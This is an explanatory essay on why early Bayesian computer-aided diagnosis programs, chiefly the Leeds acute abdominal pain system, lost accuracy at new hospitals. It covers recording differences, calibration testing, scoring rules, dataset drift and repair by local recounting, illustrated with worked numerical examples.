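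The evidence from jaundice is less favorable. Disease frequencies differed between London and Stockholm, and between Denmark and the rest of the European database, perhaps because several causes of jaundice depend heavily on drinking and local infections, whereas appendicitis is common throughout Europe. In the propositions published with the thesis, Segaar argued that patient populations differ greatly between hospitals and that doctors should adapt their diagnosis accordingly.

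Separating differences between countries from differences between hospitals makes the two positions easier to reconcile. The Airedale patients resembled those in the Leeds database, so doctors had probably selected both groups in a similar way. The small loss of performance at Airedale suggests that patients at the same stage of care differed little over 25 miles. It gives little reason to expect an equally small loss when a program moves from a surgical ward to an emergency department.

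Patients can differ a good deal between hospitals in one country, and between departments of one hospital. National differences in disease can't explain why the program's accuracy varied between the three Scottish hospitals in *How accurate is computer-aided diagnosis?*, or why it was lower in the Leeds emergency department than on the ward. So de Dombal's group may have been right that appendicitis looks much the same in Leeds and Copenhagen when doctors examine comparable patients in the same way. The program could still have failed because the two hospitals' patients weren't comparable.

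## How did wording, recording and disease lists change the program's answer?

The Leeds program worked from a form, so two identical patients could get different diagnoses if their doctors filled it in differently. This can happen when doctors define a sign differently, when patients describe the same pain in different words, or when staff leave items blank or enter them wrongly. A hospital may also file the same illness under another heading, which changes what counts as a correct answer. Accuracy can therefore fall at a new hospital even if its patients are like those at the original one.

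### The same word for different things

Suppose doctors in Leeds enter "loss of appetite" only if a patient has refused a meal, while doctors at a new hospital enter it for anyone who has eaten less than usual. In the worked example, the Leeds doctors recorded loss of appetite in 70% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of those with non-specific pain. Under the looser rule, the figures might be 80% and 50%, because many people with a stomach ache eat a little less. That would lower the likelihood ratio from 3.5 to 1.6.

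| Entries on the form | Program prints | Correct at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound tenderness and lost appetite | 92% | 85% |
| Rebound tenderness only | 56% | 58% |
| Lost appetite only | 47% | 29% |
| Neither | 9% | 9% |

For a patient with both findings, the correct odds of appendicitis are 0.57 × 6 × 1.6, or about 5.5 to 1, which is 85%. The program still multiplies by 3.5 instead of 1.6 and prints 92%. But it puts the most likely disease first in every row, so its accuracy stays at 79%.

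A looser definition of rebound tenderness would reduce accuracy more, because in this example that sign determines which disease ranks first. Whether doctors record the sign can depend on how hard they press and what reaction they count. If doctors at the new hospital count any wince, they might record it in 70% of patients with appendicitis and 30% of those with non-specific pain, instead of 60% and 10%. The program's accuracy would fall from 79% to 70%, and it would wrongly diagnose appendicitis three times as often. Recalculating the probabilities from the new hospital's forms would raise accuracy to 78%.

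When hospitals record a sign at different rates, the forms alone can't show whether the doctors or the patients differ. Patients at one hospital may come in earlier, before the sign has developed. To separate the two explanations, several doctors have to examine the same patients.

### How much did doctors disagree?

In *Observer Variation in Clinical Diagnosis* (1973), Gill and other members of the Leeds team compared the histories and examination findings that they had each recorded. They disagreed as much as earlier pessimistic predictions had suggested. They then agreed on definitions and repeated the comparison, and the disagreement fell quickly and considerably.

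The team also estimated that faulty data had caused the program to give a wrong diagnosis in at most 4.7% (about 26) of the 552 patients whose doctors used the agreed definitions. The team concluded that doctors' mistakes in collecting data need not be the main cause of wrong diagnoses.

The 4.7% is a small share of all patients but may be a large share of the program's errors. The extended Leeds trial also had 552 patients, and the program was wrong for about 47 of them. If this was the same series, faulty data could have caused up to 26 of those errors, more than half. The doctors behind this result had also written the definitions together, and doctors in another city who receive them on paper may apply them less consistently.

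A Copenhagen study gave a less encouraging picture. For *The Reliability of Medical History and Physical Examination* (Bjerregaard, Brynitz and colleagues, 1983), four clinicians examined each of 40 randomly chosen patients with acute abdominal pain. They wrote their findings and a tentative diagnosis on a special form. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement by chance:

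kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For example, suppose two doctors examine the same 100 patients and each records rebound tenderness in 30. If their entries were unrelated, they would agree on about 58 patients, nine with the sign and 49 without it. If they actually agree on 79, kappa is (0.79 − 0.58) ÷ 0.42, or 0.5. A kappa of one means perfect agreement, and zero means no more agreement than expected by chance.

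The Copenhagen clinicians disagreed more on symptoms than on diagnoses. An automatic diagnosis system was less accurate than they were and also less precise, which presumably means its answers varied more from one clinician's form to the next. The researchers thought this might explain why computer assistance had limited value.

Their explanation is plausible because doctors can reach the same diagnosis in different ways. Two doctors may disagree about rebound tenderness but both notice that the patient looks ill and lies very still. The program can use only what the doctor enters. In the worked example, it gives a patient who has lost their appetite a 92% probability of appendicitis if the doctor records rebound tenderness and 47% if the doctor records that it is absent, so one disputed sign changes the diagnosis.

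With only 40 patients, the study was too small to estimate precisely how much accuracy the program lost in this way. The program could also have scored lower than the clinicians because its probabilities were wrong. But the study does show that doctors can still disagree on what to enter when they use a common form.

Doctors can disagree even when they have the same evidence. In *Physicians' abdominal auscultation* (1998), 100 physicians listened to 12 recordings of bowel sounds, from eight patients with acute abdominal pain and four healthy volunteers, and judged each recording normal or pathological. For the healthy volunteers, the answers split 72% to 28%. Everyone heard the same recordings, so neither the patients nor the doctors' examination technique can explain that split.

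### Translation and patients' own words

A doctor can check for tenderness directly but has to rely on the patient to say what the pain feels like. In a passage reprinted in *Algorithms May Not Work on Diverse Populations in All Cultures*, Lea and Jones give differences in how people described their pain as one of the reasons the program's performance fell in Copenhagen. A Danish patient described the pain in Danish, and someone then had to match that description to a category the Leeds team had defined in English.

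A translated term can seem correct and still change how often doctors record a finding. For example, pain that comes in waves points toward small-bowel obstruction. Suppose doctors at the original hospital record it in 80% of patients with an obstruction and 20% of those with non-specific pain, a likelihood ratio of 4. If the translated term also covers steady pain that varies in strength, the figures at the new hospital might be 90% and 60%, a ratio of only 1.5. The program, still using the ratio of 4, would treat the entry as much stronger evidence of an obstruction than it was.

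The items in the Glasgow indigestion program that kept their diagnostic value in Sweden included some that depend little on wording, such as smoking. They also included some descriptions of pain, which suggests that careful translation can preserve what a question measures.

When the researchers replaced the British figures with figures from the Swedish patients, the results looked promising, although they tested the program on those same patients. Still, the new figures would probably have helped much less if translation had made the questions meaningless. The translated answers probably still distinguished one disease from another, but how strongly they indicated each disease differed from Britain. This could be because of the translation or because the Swedish patients really had different symptoms.

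### Blank entries and less experienced staff

A program needs a rule for items left blank. It can skip a blank item, which leaves the odds unchanged, or treat the finding as absent, which counts as evidence. For example, the doctor might forget to ask the patient with rebound tenderness and lost appetite about appetite. A program that skips the blank then prints 77% for appendicitis, and one that treats lost appetite as absent prints 56%. With the full information, either program would have printed 92%.

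Skipping is safer, but the program still loses whatever the item would have contributed. Rogers and colleagues describe a 1971 program by Nordyke and colleagues for judging whether a patient's thyroid was overactive, normal or underactive. Its accuracy rose as it received more findings:

| Information available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| History, age and weight | 79% |
| Also tremor, skin and pulse | 83% |
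| Also the feel of the thyroid | 89% |
| Also the speed of the ankle reflex | 94% |
| Also three laboratory tests | 96% |

In the same review, the Leeds team's program for disorders of the lower digestive tract was 77 to 85% accurate, depending on the information available. Accuracy could therefore fall by several percentage points at a hospital where staff often left out the more useful items, even if the patients were the same.

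Other items hardly matter. In a study of liver disease, Burbank cut the number of findings from 140 to 70, and accuracy on new patients rose. Pipberger and colleagues found that 55 of 498 items were enough to distinguish the causes of chest pain. But these researchers chose which items to drop. A busy doctor is more likely to skip whatever takes longest to ask about, or to fill in less of the form for patients who don't seem very ill. A blank is then a clue to the diagnosis, and what it suggests differs between hospitals.

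Sometimes the whole form was missing. In the eight-hospital British study, Adams and colleagues required a form for 12,610 patients, but doctors completed it for only 9,751 (77%). Missing forms affect which patients count toward the program's accuracy, though they don't make the program wrong about those patients.

Even occasional recording errors can make the program less accurate. Suppose inexperienced staff record rebound tenderness wrongly in one patient out of ten, whether or not the patient has it. They would then record it in 58% of patients with appendicitis instead of 60%, but in 18% of patients with non-specific pain instead of 10%. The second figure changes more because most patients with non-specific pain don't have the sign, so there are more chances to record it by mistake. The sign's likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to 3.2, and the program's accuracy from 79% to 73%.

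Recounting the probabilities would raise accuracy only to about 76%, because random mistakes destroy some of the information, whereas a consistently looser definition may preserve most of it. A real program uses many more findings, whose errors may partly cancel out or add up, so these percentages are not estimates for any real hospital. They do show that junior staff who are careful most of the time could still lower a program's accuracy. Adams and colleagues believed that junior staff had lowered accuracy in their study.

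### Different headings for the same illness

Lea and Jones also write that Leeds and Copenhagen classified the "acute abdomen" differently. They attribute Copenhagen's inclusion of urinary stones and salpingitis (infected fallopian tubes) to how patients moved through each hospital. For example, one hospital might send a woman with suspected salpingitis straight to a gynecologist, while another might have a surgeon see her first. The two cities could still have had the same number of such patients.

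The program had no entry for either condition, so it could not diagnose these patients correctly, although they were probably too few to explain most of the performance loss.

Adding the missing diseases would help only if the program could distinguish them from those already listed. Salpingitis, for example, can cause pain and tenderness low in the abdomen, as appendicitis does. According to Rogers and colleagues, how finely a list divides diseases can matter as much as which diseases it includes. Programs that classified the thyroid as overactive, normal or underactive were mostly over 90% accurate, but they did very poorly at identifying the specific disorder.

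Hospitals can also use the same diagnostic heading for different groups of patients. Leeds counted urinary infections as non-specific abdominal pain, so that diagnosis for a patient with a urinary infection could be correct in Leeds but wrong at a hospital that listed these infections separately.

The rule for accepting a final diagnosis can make a similar difference. During the 1971 Leeds trial, surgeons operated on more than 20 patients and found nothing that needed surgery. The team counted these patients as having non-specific pain. A hospital that didn't send removed appendixes to a pathologist might record many such patients as having appendicitis. If it did so for 20 patients whom the program had correctly diagnosed with non-specific pain, the program's measured accuracy would drop from 91.8% to about 85%, even though its answers were the same.

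The threshold used for a blood test could also change which disease a patient was recorded as having. The Leeds team accepted a level of the enzyme amylase above 1,000 Somogyi units (an older laboratory measure) as evidence of pancreatitis. A hospital with a lower threshold would diagnose pancreatitis in more patients, including milder cases, so its figures for how often each symptom occurs in pancreatitis would differ from those in Leeds.

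In Copenhagen, at least one important final diagnosis, non-specific abdominal pain, seems to have been fairly reliable. *Prognosis of acute nonspecific abdominal pain* (Jess, Bjerregaard and colleagues, 1982) followed 230 patients for five years after a hospital stay for such pain. Eleven died, only one from a cause related to the original symptoms, and the researchers couldn't trace 21. Of the other 198, 77% stayed healthy and free of symptoms. Fourteen returned to hospital with acute abdominal pain, and five of these had appendicitis. Even if doctors had missed appendicitis in all five the first time, that would be only 2.5% of the 198. If the patients in the 1976 test were similar, appendicitis misdiagnosed as non-specific pain would explain little of the program's performance loss.

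Final diagnoses are much less certain when no operation or test can settle them. Rogers and colleagues cite a 1974 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which well-trained clinicians made psychiatric diagnoses from prepared records. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, averaged only 0.45 and ranged from 0.25 to 0.80. A program built on one group's psychiatric diagnoses could score badly against another group's even if both groups saw the same patients.

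### Would standard definitions have solved the problem?

In 1972 D. J. Croft argued that the main obstacle to computer diagnosis was poor knowledge of the findings that go with each disease. Rogers and colleagues report that Croft thought no substantial improvement was possible until researchers had defined these clinical profiles more accurately for major diseases. Croft expected large, standardized databases to help more than better formulas, because ten formulas had differed little on the same data.

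The observer studies support part of this argument. A profile can't be accurate if doctors mean different things by the findings in it, and the Leeds doctors reduced their disagreement by writing definitions. Old hospital records are a poor substitute for standard forms because they are often incomplete and hard to interpret, and each doctor recorded different things. Standard forms avoid much of this, but a hospital can collect them only as fast as new patients arrive.

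The eight-hospital study gives a better test of Croft's argument, because it had much of what Croft wanted. The hospitals used a common form, and the program drew on a large international database. The project leaders agreed in advance on criteria for judging whether a diagnosis was correct. At least two people independently checked each patient's data and sent disputed cases back to the hospital's project leader. Yet the program was right for only 68.2% of patients. These measures may have helped, but they weren't enough to restore the accuracy the program had shown on the Leeds ward.

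The jaundice patients in London and Stockholm also differed in ways that definitions can't remove, such as age. Their recorded symptoms are less clear evidence that the patients themselves differed. The Stockholm patients' shorter illness could explain why their records showed fewer symptoms, but so could doctors asking fewer questions or recording fewer of the answers.

A more basic difficulty with Croft's proposal is that a disease's findings change as it develops, so it has no single fixed profile. The rheumatology program AI/RHEUM used specialists' explicit criteria and still missed many cases among Dutch outpatients, whose disease was often at an early stage. Better definitions would make each hospital's profile more accurate, but the profiles would still differ.

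The Leeds forms and definitions could ensure that doctors asked the same questions and knew what each entry meant. In the eight-hospital study, most users who answered a survey said they became familiar with the forms within two or three days. But a form can't control how a patient describes pain, how firmly a doctor presses or whether a busy doctor completes every item. It also can't provide the result of a test that a hospital didn't do. Brighton, one of the eight hospitals, contributed no patients from before the program arrived because it lacked the pathology evidence it needed for that period.

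New definitions also have to match those behind the program's probabilities. Suppose a hospital defines rebound tenderness more strictly than the doctors who supplied the database did, and now records the sign in 40% of patients with appendicitis and 2% of those with non-specific pain. The sign is now much stronger evidence of appendicitis, with a likelihood ratio of 20 instead of 6. But the program still uses the old probabilities, so its accuracy falls from 79% to 77%. Its accuracy rises, to about 80%, only after someone recalculates the probabilities using the new definition.

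## Why did the programs give no sign that they had become less reliable?

Earlier arrivals, looser definitions and unlisted diseases could all make a program less accurate, but its printouts looked the same. A program calculates from the entries on the form and the figures in its database, and neither shows whether those figures suit the hospital. In the worked example, the program gives a patient with rebound tenderness and lost appetite a 92% probability of appendicitis in Leeds, and it would give the same figure in any other city. The share of such patients who turn out to have appendicitis does change, but staff learn that only by following them up.

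The Leeds printout included a track record, such as the 19 correct diagnoses of small-bowel obstruction out of 21. But a track record copied to a new hospital along with the program would describe patients in Leeds. It would become useful only after the new hospital had entered many of its own final diagnoses.

### Probabilities that always add up to 100%

The last step of Bayes' rule divides the product for each disease by the sum of the products for all the diseases on the list. This makes the printed probabilities total 100%, but it discards the sum, the only number that measures how well the findings fit the list as a whole.

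A patient might have a disease that isn't on the list. As in the worked example, the program can choose only between appendicitis and non-specific pain, with prior probabilities of 36.3% and 63.7%. This patient's combination of findings occurs in one in 1,000 patients with appendicitis and one in 10,000 with non-specific pain. The table compares this patient with one whose combination of findings is 100 times as common in both diseases.

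| Patient's findings | Product for appendicitis | Product for non-specific pain | Sum | Printed for appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare in both diseases | 0.363 × 0.001 = 0.000363 | 0.637 × 0.0001 = 0.000064 | 0.000427 | 85% |
| 100 times as common in both | 0.363 × 0.1 = 0.0363 | 0.637 × 0.01 = 0.0064 | 0.0427 | 85% |

The doctor sees 85% in both cases, although about one listed patient in 2,300 would have the first combination and about one in 23 would have the second.

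The arithmetic is correct, but the result holds only if the patient has one of the two listed diseases. Suppose that for every 234 patients with a listed disease there are five with a ruptured ovarian cyst, and that one in 20 patients with a cyst has the rare combination of findings. The expected numbers of patients with this combination are 0.085 with appendicitis, 0.015 with non-specific pain and 0.25 with a cyst. A program that listed ovarian cysts would print 71% for a cyst and 24% for appendicitis.

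Builders could not easily solve this by adding a heading for "other diseases", because diseases such as a ruptured cyst and a perforated bowel tumor have too little in common to give a typical set of findings to count. Listing more diseases also had problems, and Hasman reports that attempts to extend the Leeds program to areas such as gynecological disorders were unsuccessful.

The program therefore relied on doctors to screen out unsuitable patients. Hasman points out that when a program has a limited list of diagnoses, a clinician has to judge whether to enter a patient at all. That judgment is hardest when the diagnosis is unclear, which is also when a doctor is most likely to want the program's help. The submarine corpsman whose patient was vomiting blood had an obvious reason to overrule the program, but a patient with an infected fallopian tube shows no such clear warning sign.

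### Why the probabilities were often close to 0 or 100%

*The Bayesian approach to computer-aided diagnosis* calls the independence assumption "most unlikely to be met" in practice. In the earlier example, entering rebound tenderness twice raised the probability of appendicitis from 77% to 95%, and each further entry of the same finding would raise it more.

Imagine a form with several such entries. Each is present in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 30% of those with non-specific pain, and every patient has either all of them or none.

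| Entries for the same thing | Printed for appendicitis if all are present | Printed for appendicitis if all are absent | Average probability of the program's first choice | Share of first choices that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 25% | 66% | 66% |
| 3 | 82% | 10% | 87% | 66% |
| 5 | 95% | 3% | 96% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 66% |

With ten entries, the program gives its first choice 99.8% on average and is wrong about a third of the time.

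Findings on a real form overlap only partly, so the effect is weaker. But the Leeds program printed 99.99% for the woman with the obstructed bowel, who had pain that came in waves, vomiting, constipation and a swollen abdomen. These findings tend to develop together as a blockage gets worse, so the program probably counted some of the same evidence more than once.

This overconfidence also existed at the home hospital, but it did little harm there as long as the first choice was usually right. After a program is transferred to a new hospital, it can make errors look certain. In San Diego, ignoring any diagnosis with a probability below 50% still let through 27 wrong diagnoses in patients with non-specific pain.

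### Refusals and doctors' doubts

The Leeds system had one safeguard, which its developers described as failing safe. It gave no diagnosis for the two patients whose findings the doctors couldn't agree on.

The safeguard depended entirely on doctors noticing the disagreement before the computer calculated anything. It could identify a patient whose signs were hard to interpret, but not a problem caused by a change of hospital, because doctors at the new hospital may all agree that a patient has rebound tenderness while using a looser definition than the one in Leeds. Hasman warns that the program may become dangerous where people interpret its terms differently.

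A doctor could also disagree with the printout, but disagreement doesn't show who is wrong. When only one of them was right, it was more often the program on the Leeds ward but more often the doctor in San Diego. Someone who had read the Leeds results and then moved to San Diego would have had good reason to trust the program over the doctor, even though the doctor was more often right there.

Hasman describes a study by Vissers of hospital residents who treated fractures in an emergency department. The residents were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses, but fewer than 60% of the diagnoses were correct. Hasman uses this to explain why doctors seldom consult diagnostic programs, since doctors who feel sure see no need to check. The result also suggests that when a doctor and a program disagree, neither the doctor's confidence nor the certainty the program reports is a good guide to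 which of them is wrong.

### A warning for unusual patients

J. Hilden and B. Bjerregaard, who helped measure the program's losses in Copenhagen, also worked on ways to detect unreliable answers. In 1976 they published a paper on computer-aided diagnosis and the atypical case, in the same book as the Copenhagen test.

A program can recognize an atypical case by keeping the sum that Bayes' rule normally discards. In the example of the unlisted disease, the sum was 0.000427 for the rare combination and 0.0427 for the common one. A warning printed beside the 85% for the rare combination would show the doctor that the findings fitted neither disease well.

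The sum means little by itself, because it shrinks as the form gets longer. If 20 findings are unrelated and each is present in half of all patients, any given combination occurs in only about one patient in a million. The program therefore has to compare the new patient's sum with those of past patients who had the same items recorded. It might, for example, issue a warning when the sum is lower than 99% of theirs.

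The independence assumption could also make a program flag an ordinary patient as unusual. If ten entries record the same thing and 60% of appendicitis patients have it, then 60% of them have all ten entries. A program that treats the entries as independent calculates this share as 0.6^10, or 0.6%. Comparing a patient's sum with those of past patients reduces this problem, because ordinary past patients would have low sums too.

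Such a warning is best at catching unusual combinations of findings, including some caused by a mistyped code. It misses an unlisted disease that resembles a listed one, as salpingitis can resemble appendicitis. It can also miss a change of hospital if each patient at the new one looks ordinary.

This happens in the earlier example of a hospital where patients come in sooner and only 30% of those with appendicitis have rebound tenderness. The least common combination in Leeds is rebound tenderness without lost appetite, which occurs in 12% of patients there and 8% at the new hospital. A warning for this combination would therefore appear less often at the new hospital, even though the program's accuracy falls from 79% to 68%.

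A looser definition of rebound tenderness has the opposite effect. In the earlier example of doctors who counted any wince, the same combination occurs in 23% of patients, and the warning would appear about twice as often as in Leeds. A single warning would mean little, but a hospital that tracked how often the warning appeared would have a reason to investigate.

### Testing whether a stated 90% is right

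In 1978 the two Copenhagen researchers and J. D. F. Habbema, of Erasmus University in Rotterdam, published three linked papers titled *The Measurement of Performance in Probabilistic Diagnosis*. They illustrated their methods with data from the Copenhagen study of acute abdominal pain.

In the first paper, Habbema, Hilden and Bjerregaard (1978) objected that ordinary error rates measure only one aspect of a program's performance, and only crudely. They proposed adding two tables to the usual count of right and wrong answers, one that separates confident diagnoses from doubtful ones and another that covers the diseases to which the program assigns a low probability.

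The worked example shows what the first of these can add. A diagnosis counts as doubtful here if the program gives its first choice a probability below 80%, and as confident otherwise. In Leeds, 92% of confident diagnoses and 54% of doubtful ones would be right. At the hospital where patients come in sooner, the figures would be 86% and 39%. A doctor there could still put some trust in a confident diagnosis, but a doubtful one would be right less often than a coin toss between the two diseases.

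A surgeon would use the table of improbable diseases for a different purpose, to decide whether a disease can safely be ruled out. The program gives a 9% probability of appendicitis when a patient has neither finding. In Leeds, about nine in 100 such patients would have appendicitis, but at the hospital where patients arrive earlier, about 14 would. A surgeon there who sent all of them home would miss about 50% more cases than the printout implied.

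In the second paper, Hilden, Habbema and Bjerregaard (1978) offered statistical tests of calibration. A simple test starts from the comparison that Templeton and colleagues had made, between the probabilities a program gave its first choices and how many were right, and asks whether chance could explain the difference:

z = (number right − sum of stated probabilities) ÷ √(sum of p × (1 − p))

Here p is the probability the program gave to its first-choice diagnosis for each patient. If these probabilities are sound, z is unlikely to be above about 2 or below about −2 by chance.

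At the hospital with earlier arrivals, the program would give its first-choice diagnoses an average probability of 77%, so about 232 of 300 patients should be diagnosed correctly. Only about 205 would be. The denominator of z is about 6.5, so z is about −4. A hospital that followed up 300 patients would therefore have strong evidence that the printed probabilities were too high.

Hilden and colleagues looked for two faults, overconfidence (as in the example with ten entries for the same thing) and "size bias", in which a program diagnoses common diseases too often. Too few recorded cases of a disease can cause size bias. If 5% of patients with pancreatitis have a certain finding and the database contains only eight patients with the disease, there are about two chances in three that none of the eight had the finding. Unless the builders adjust for this, the program treats the finding as impossible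 in pancreatitis and shifts the probability to a more common disease.

Finding errors of this kind requires checking each disease separately. If the program still used the Leeds prior probabilities at the hospital where only one patient in 11 has appendicitis, it would give its first choices an average probability of 81%, and 87% of them would be right. A test of first choices alone would therefore make the program look too cautious. But its probabilities for appendicitis, added up over 1,100 patients, would total about 274 cases, though only 100 patients would have the disease.

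### Scores that reward exaggeration

The third paper was about scoring rules, which turn a stated probability and the final diagnosis into a score. Hilden and colleagues argued that a rule should be "proper", meaning a program gets its best average score by stating the true probabilities.

Suppose each patient in a group has a 70% chance of appendicitis and a 30% chance of non-specific pain. One program gives appendicitis a probability of 70% and another gives it 99%. Both are right for 70% of the patients, so their accuracy is the same. A proper scoring rule would distinguish them. One such rule penalizes each answer by the square of the difference between 1 and the probability given to the true disease. The average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, for the first program and 0.7 × 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.99², or about 0.29, for the second, so the second program scores worse.

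A more obvious rule is to average the probability given to the true disease. This rule gives a higher score to the program with exaggerated probabilities (about 70%) than to the one with accurate probabilities (58%).

The Leeds team reported that in 1971 the program gave the eventual diagnosis an average probability of 84.7%. The team took this to mean that when the program was wrong, it usually ranked the correct disease second. The average doesn't establish that, because it would also have been 84.7% if the program had given the correct disease about 92% in each of its 279 successes and 0% in each of its 25 failures. The average is also a poor guide to whether the program was overconfident, since exaggerated probabilities would have raised it.

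Hilden and colleagues also distinguished three properties that are easy to confuse:

- Sharpness is how close the stated probabilities are to 0 or 100%.
- Reliability, the papers' word for calibration, is whether those probabilities match what happens.
- Discriminatory ability is how well the predictions agree with patients' actual diagnoses.

In the worked example, a program that gave every Leeds patient 64% for non-specific pain and 36% for appendicitis would be perfectly reliable but useless for telling one patient from another. The program with ten entries for the same thing is very sharp, meaning that its probabilities are close to 0% or 100%, but very unreliable. A doctor reading a printout can see only how sharp the program is, and sharpness may hardly change when the program moves to a new hospital.

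The 1978 methods could have detected most of the losses in the transfer studies if someone had collected enough final diagnoses. But they could not show that a program would be reliable at another hospital. Calibration depends on the patients as well as the program, so a program that passed every test in Leeds could fail the same tests in Copenhagen.

### What can a hospital notice without final diagnoses?

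A hospital can track how often staff record each finding and compare these rates with the home hospital's, without any follow-up. The table makes this comparison for the earlier examples and for a new one in which patients come in sooner and doctors also use a looser definition. In the new example, doctors record rebound tenderness in 40% of patients with appendicitis and 21% of those with non-specific pain.

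| Hospital | Average probability of first choice | First choices that are right | Patients with rebound tenderness recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 79% | 79% | 28% |
| Appendicitis is rarer | 81% | 87% | 15% |
| Patients arrive earlier | 77% | 68% | 17% |
| Doctors use a looser definition | 77% | 70% | 45% |
| Patients arrive earlier and doctors use a looser definition | 76% | 65% | 28% |

The program's average stated probability stays between 76 and 81%, although its accuracy ranges from 65 to 87%. The frequency of rebound tenderness is much more informative because it changes sharply in three of the four new hospitals.

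A change in how often doctors record a finding doesn't show whether a program has become less accurate. Doctors record rebound tenderness about equally often in a hospital where appendicitis is rarer and in one where patients arrive earlier, yet accuracy rises in the first and falls in the second. Checking lost appetite as well would help to tell the two apart, because it would fall from 38% of patients to 25% where appendicitis was rarer and stay the same where patients arrived earlier.

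At the last hospital, the two changes cancel out, so doctors record each finding as often as in Leeds, but the program is wrong for more than a third of patients. Both findings are present together in 13% of patients instead of 17%. A hospital would need about 400 forms to detect this difference reliably, compared with about 70 followed-up patients to detect the fall in accuracy.

Researchers now call such changes "dataset shift". In *Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health*, Sáez, Ferri and García-Gómez (2024) distinguish changes in the recorded data, changes in how common each outcome is, and changes in the relationship between the data and the outcomes. A hospital can monitor the first kind directly from its records. The other two may also affect the records, as in the table, but confirming them requires final diagnoses.

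Sáez and colleagues want clinical systems to warn users when a patient's data show a pattern that is new to the system. A program could use the discarded sum to give a similar warning. They also want hospitals to keep measuring each system's performance on their own patients after installation. These proposals don't establish how many failures a warning would catch.

In an example from Sáez and colleagues, a caller reports that a 20-year-old student is struggling to breathe, and a triage system classifies the case as not life-threatening. The student dies of a blood clot in the lungs. She had recently started taking oral contraceptives, which increase the risk of clots, but this was not entered into the system. They ask whether the system should have warned of high uncertainty or requested more information. A warning based on unusual data might not have helped, because breathlessness in a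 young person with no known lung disease is not unusual. A system that asked about medication might have done better, but its designers would have had to foresee the need.

### Following patients up, and fifteen years in Scotland

It is therefore hard to detect a loss of accuracy without final diagnoses. With them, a hospital can quickly find a loss as large as the one in Copenhagen. If a program that was right for 91.8% of patients at home is right for only 33 of the first 50 at a new hospital, its true accuracy there is probably between about 52% and 78%. Smaller losses take much longer to find. A hospital would need to follow up about 560 patients to reliably detect a fall from 78% to 73%.

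Follow-up also takes effort that a hospital may not plan for. The 1978 papers cite research on weather forecasting, where forecasters soon learn whether it rained. A surgeon who operates usually learns what was wrong with the patient, but may never hear again about someone who went home with non-specific pain. If that patient's appendix bursts and another hospital treats it, the first hospital's records still show the program's answer as correct.

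The 1992 Scottish audit shows how large an unnoticed loss could become. If the fall from 78% to 55% was steady over the 15 years, the program lost about 1.5 percentage points a year. The hospital would have needed more than 10,000 patients in each year to detect a change that small between consecutive years. Comparing results five years apart would have required only about 500 patients at each date, so a hospital has to keep its early results to notice a slow decline.

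Wong and colleagues call this one of the first known examples of data drift, in which a program gets worse because patients' data or outcomes change over time. They consider modern systems just as vulnerable. Susan Clamp recalls that doctors gradually stopped entering obvious cases, which offers a rival explanation.

The stable accuracy of the resident doctors could help to decide between these explanations, depending on which patients the audit included. If it scored the doctors on the same patients as the program, a growing share of difficult cases should have lowered their accuracy too. If it scored them on every patient who came in with abdominal pain, their accuracy would have stayed the same whichever cases they entered into the computer.

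Comparing accuracy with the program's own probabilities could also have helped. In the worked example, suppose doctors stop entering patients with both findings or neither, whose diagnoses are clearer, and enter only those with one of the two. Accuracy falls from 79% to 54%, and so does the average probability of the first choice. With drift, as in the table above, accuracy can drop while the average stated probability hardly changes. The comparison works less well if the program prints probabilities near 100% even for difficult patients, which can happen when findings overlap.

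Drift would mean that the program's figures no longer suited the patients and needed updating. Selective use would mean that the audit was comparing easier patients in the early years with harder ones later, in which case updating the figures might help little. The hospital could have found out which had happened by keeping a form for every patient, including the obvious cases, and running them all through the program afterwards.

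## Which repairs worked: local data, pooled data or simpler programs?

A hospital whose borrowed program did badly had three main ways to repair it: recalculate the probabilities from its own patients, switch to figures pooled from many hospitals, or use a simpler program that relied on fewer findings. All three probably helped, but it is hard to tell by how much because researchers rarely tested the repaired and unrepaired versions on the same new patients. Sutton's Scottish test, *How accurate is computer-aided diagnosis?*, is an exception. Its amended program did better than the original but still did worse than the clinicians.

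### Recounting on local patients

A recount replaces every prior and conditional probability with figures from the new hospital's forms. It can correct for differences in both patients and recording habits without anyone having to find out which caused the loss. Correcting only the prior probabilities is much quicker but leaves the conditional probabilities of the findings unchanged.

The best-known recalculation from local data followed the jaundice program's failed transfer to Stockholm, where the program, using figures from London, had put only 49% of 144 patients in the right diagnostic group. The researchers recalculated the probabilities from those 144 patients and ran the same patients through the program again. This time it put 97% of them in the right group, and its probabilities seemed well calibrated.

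The 97% is inflated because the program was tested on the same 144 patients who had supplied its figures. Suppose three of them had a certain disease and one of those three happened to have a nosebleed. After the recount, the program's figure for nosebleeds in that disease would be one in three. If no patient in the other disease groups had a nosebleed, the program would diagnose this patient correctly because of a coincidence.

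With enough findings, coincidences alone can produce a high score. Suppose 144 patients are divided equally among 12 diseases, and each patient has 82 yes-or-no findings decided by coin toss. The findings contain no information about the diseases, so a program should do no better than guessing, or one patient in 12 (8%). But if it estimates its probabilities from these patients and then diagnoses the same patients, it will be right for about 80% of them. Its probabilities would also appear well calibrated, so the good calibration in Stockholm is no more reassuring than the 97%.

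The size of the inflation depends on how many probabilities the program estimates and from how many patients. The Stockholm program estimated about 980 conditional probabilities (up to 82 findings in 12 groups) from 144 patients. A Danish program for jaundice estimated only about 290 (22 findings in 13 groups) from 982 patients with a final diagnosis. It was right for 76% of those patients and for 81 of 108 new ones (75%), so testing it on its own data had made little difference. If the Stockholm program could do about as well on new patients, the recount would still have been a large improvement on 49%, but that is a guess because the two programs used different findings and groups.

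The fairest test would be to run new Stockholm patients through the program twice, once with the London figures and once with the Stockholm ones. The researchers recommended prospective studies. An easier check is to subtract each patient from the counts before diagnosing that patient, then add the patient back. In the coin-toss example, this would lower accuracy to about the level of guessing. This check can't show whether the figures will still suit next year's patients.

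The recount of the Glasgow indigestion program in Sweden had the same limitation, and with up to 160 findings and ten diagnoses, some findings could easily have matched diagnoses by chance.

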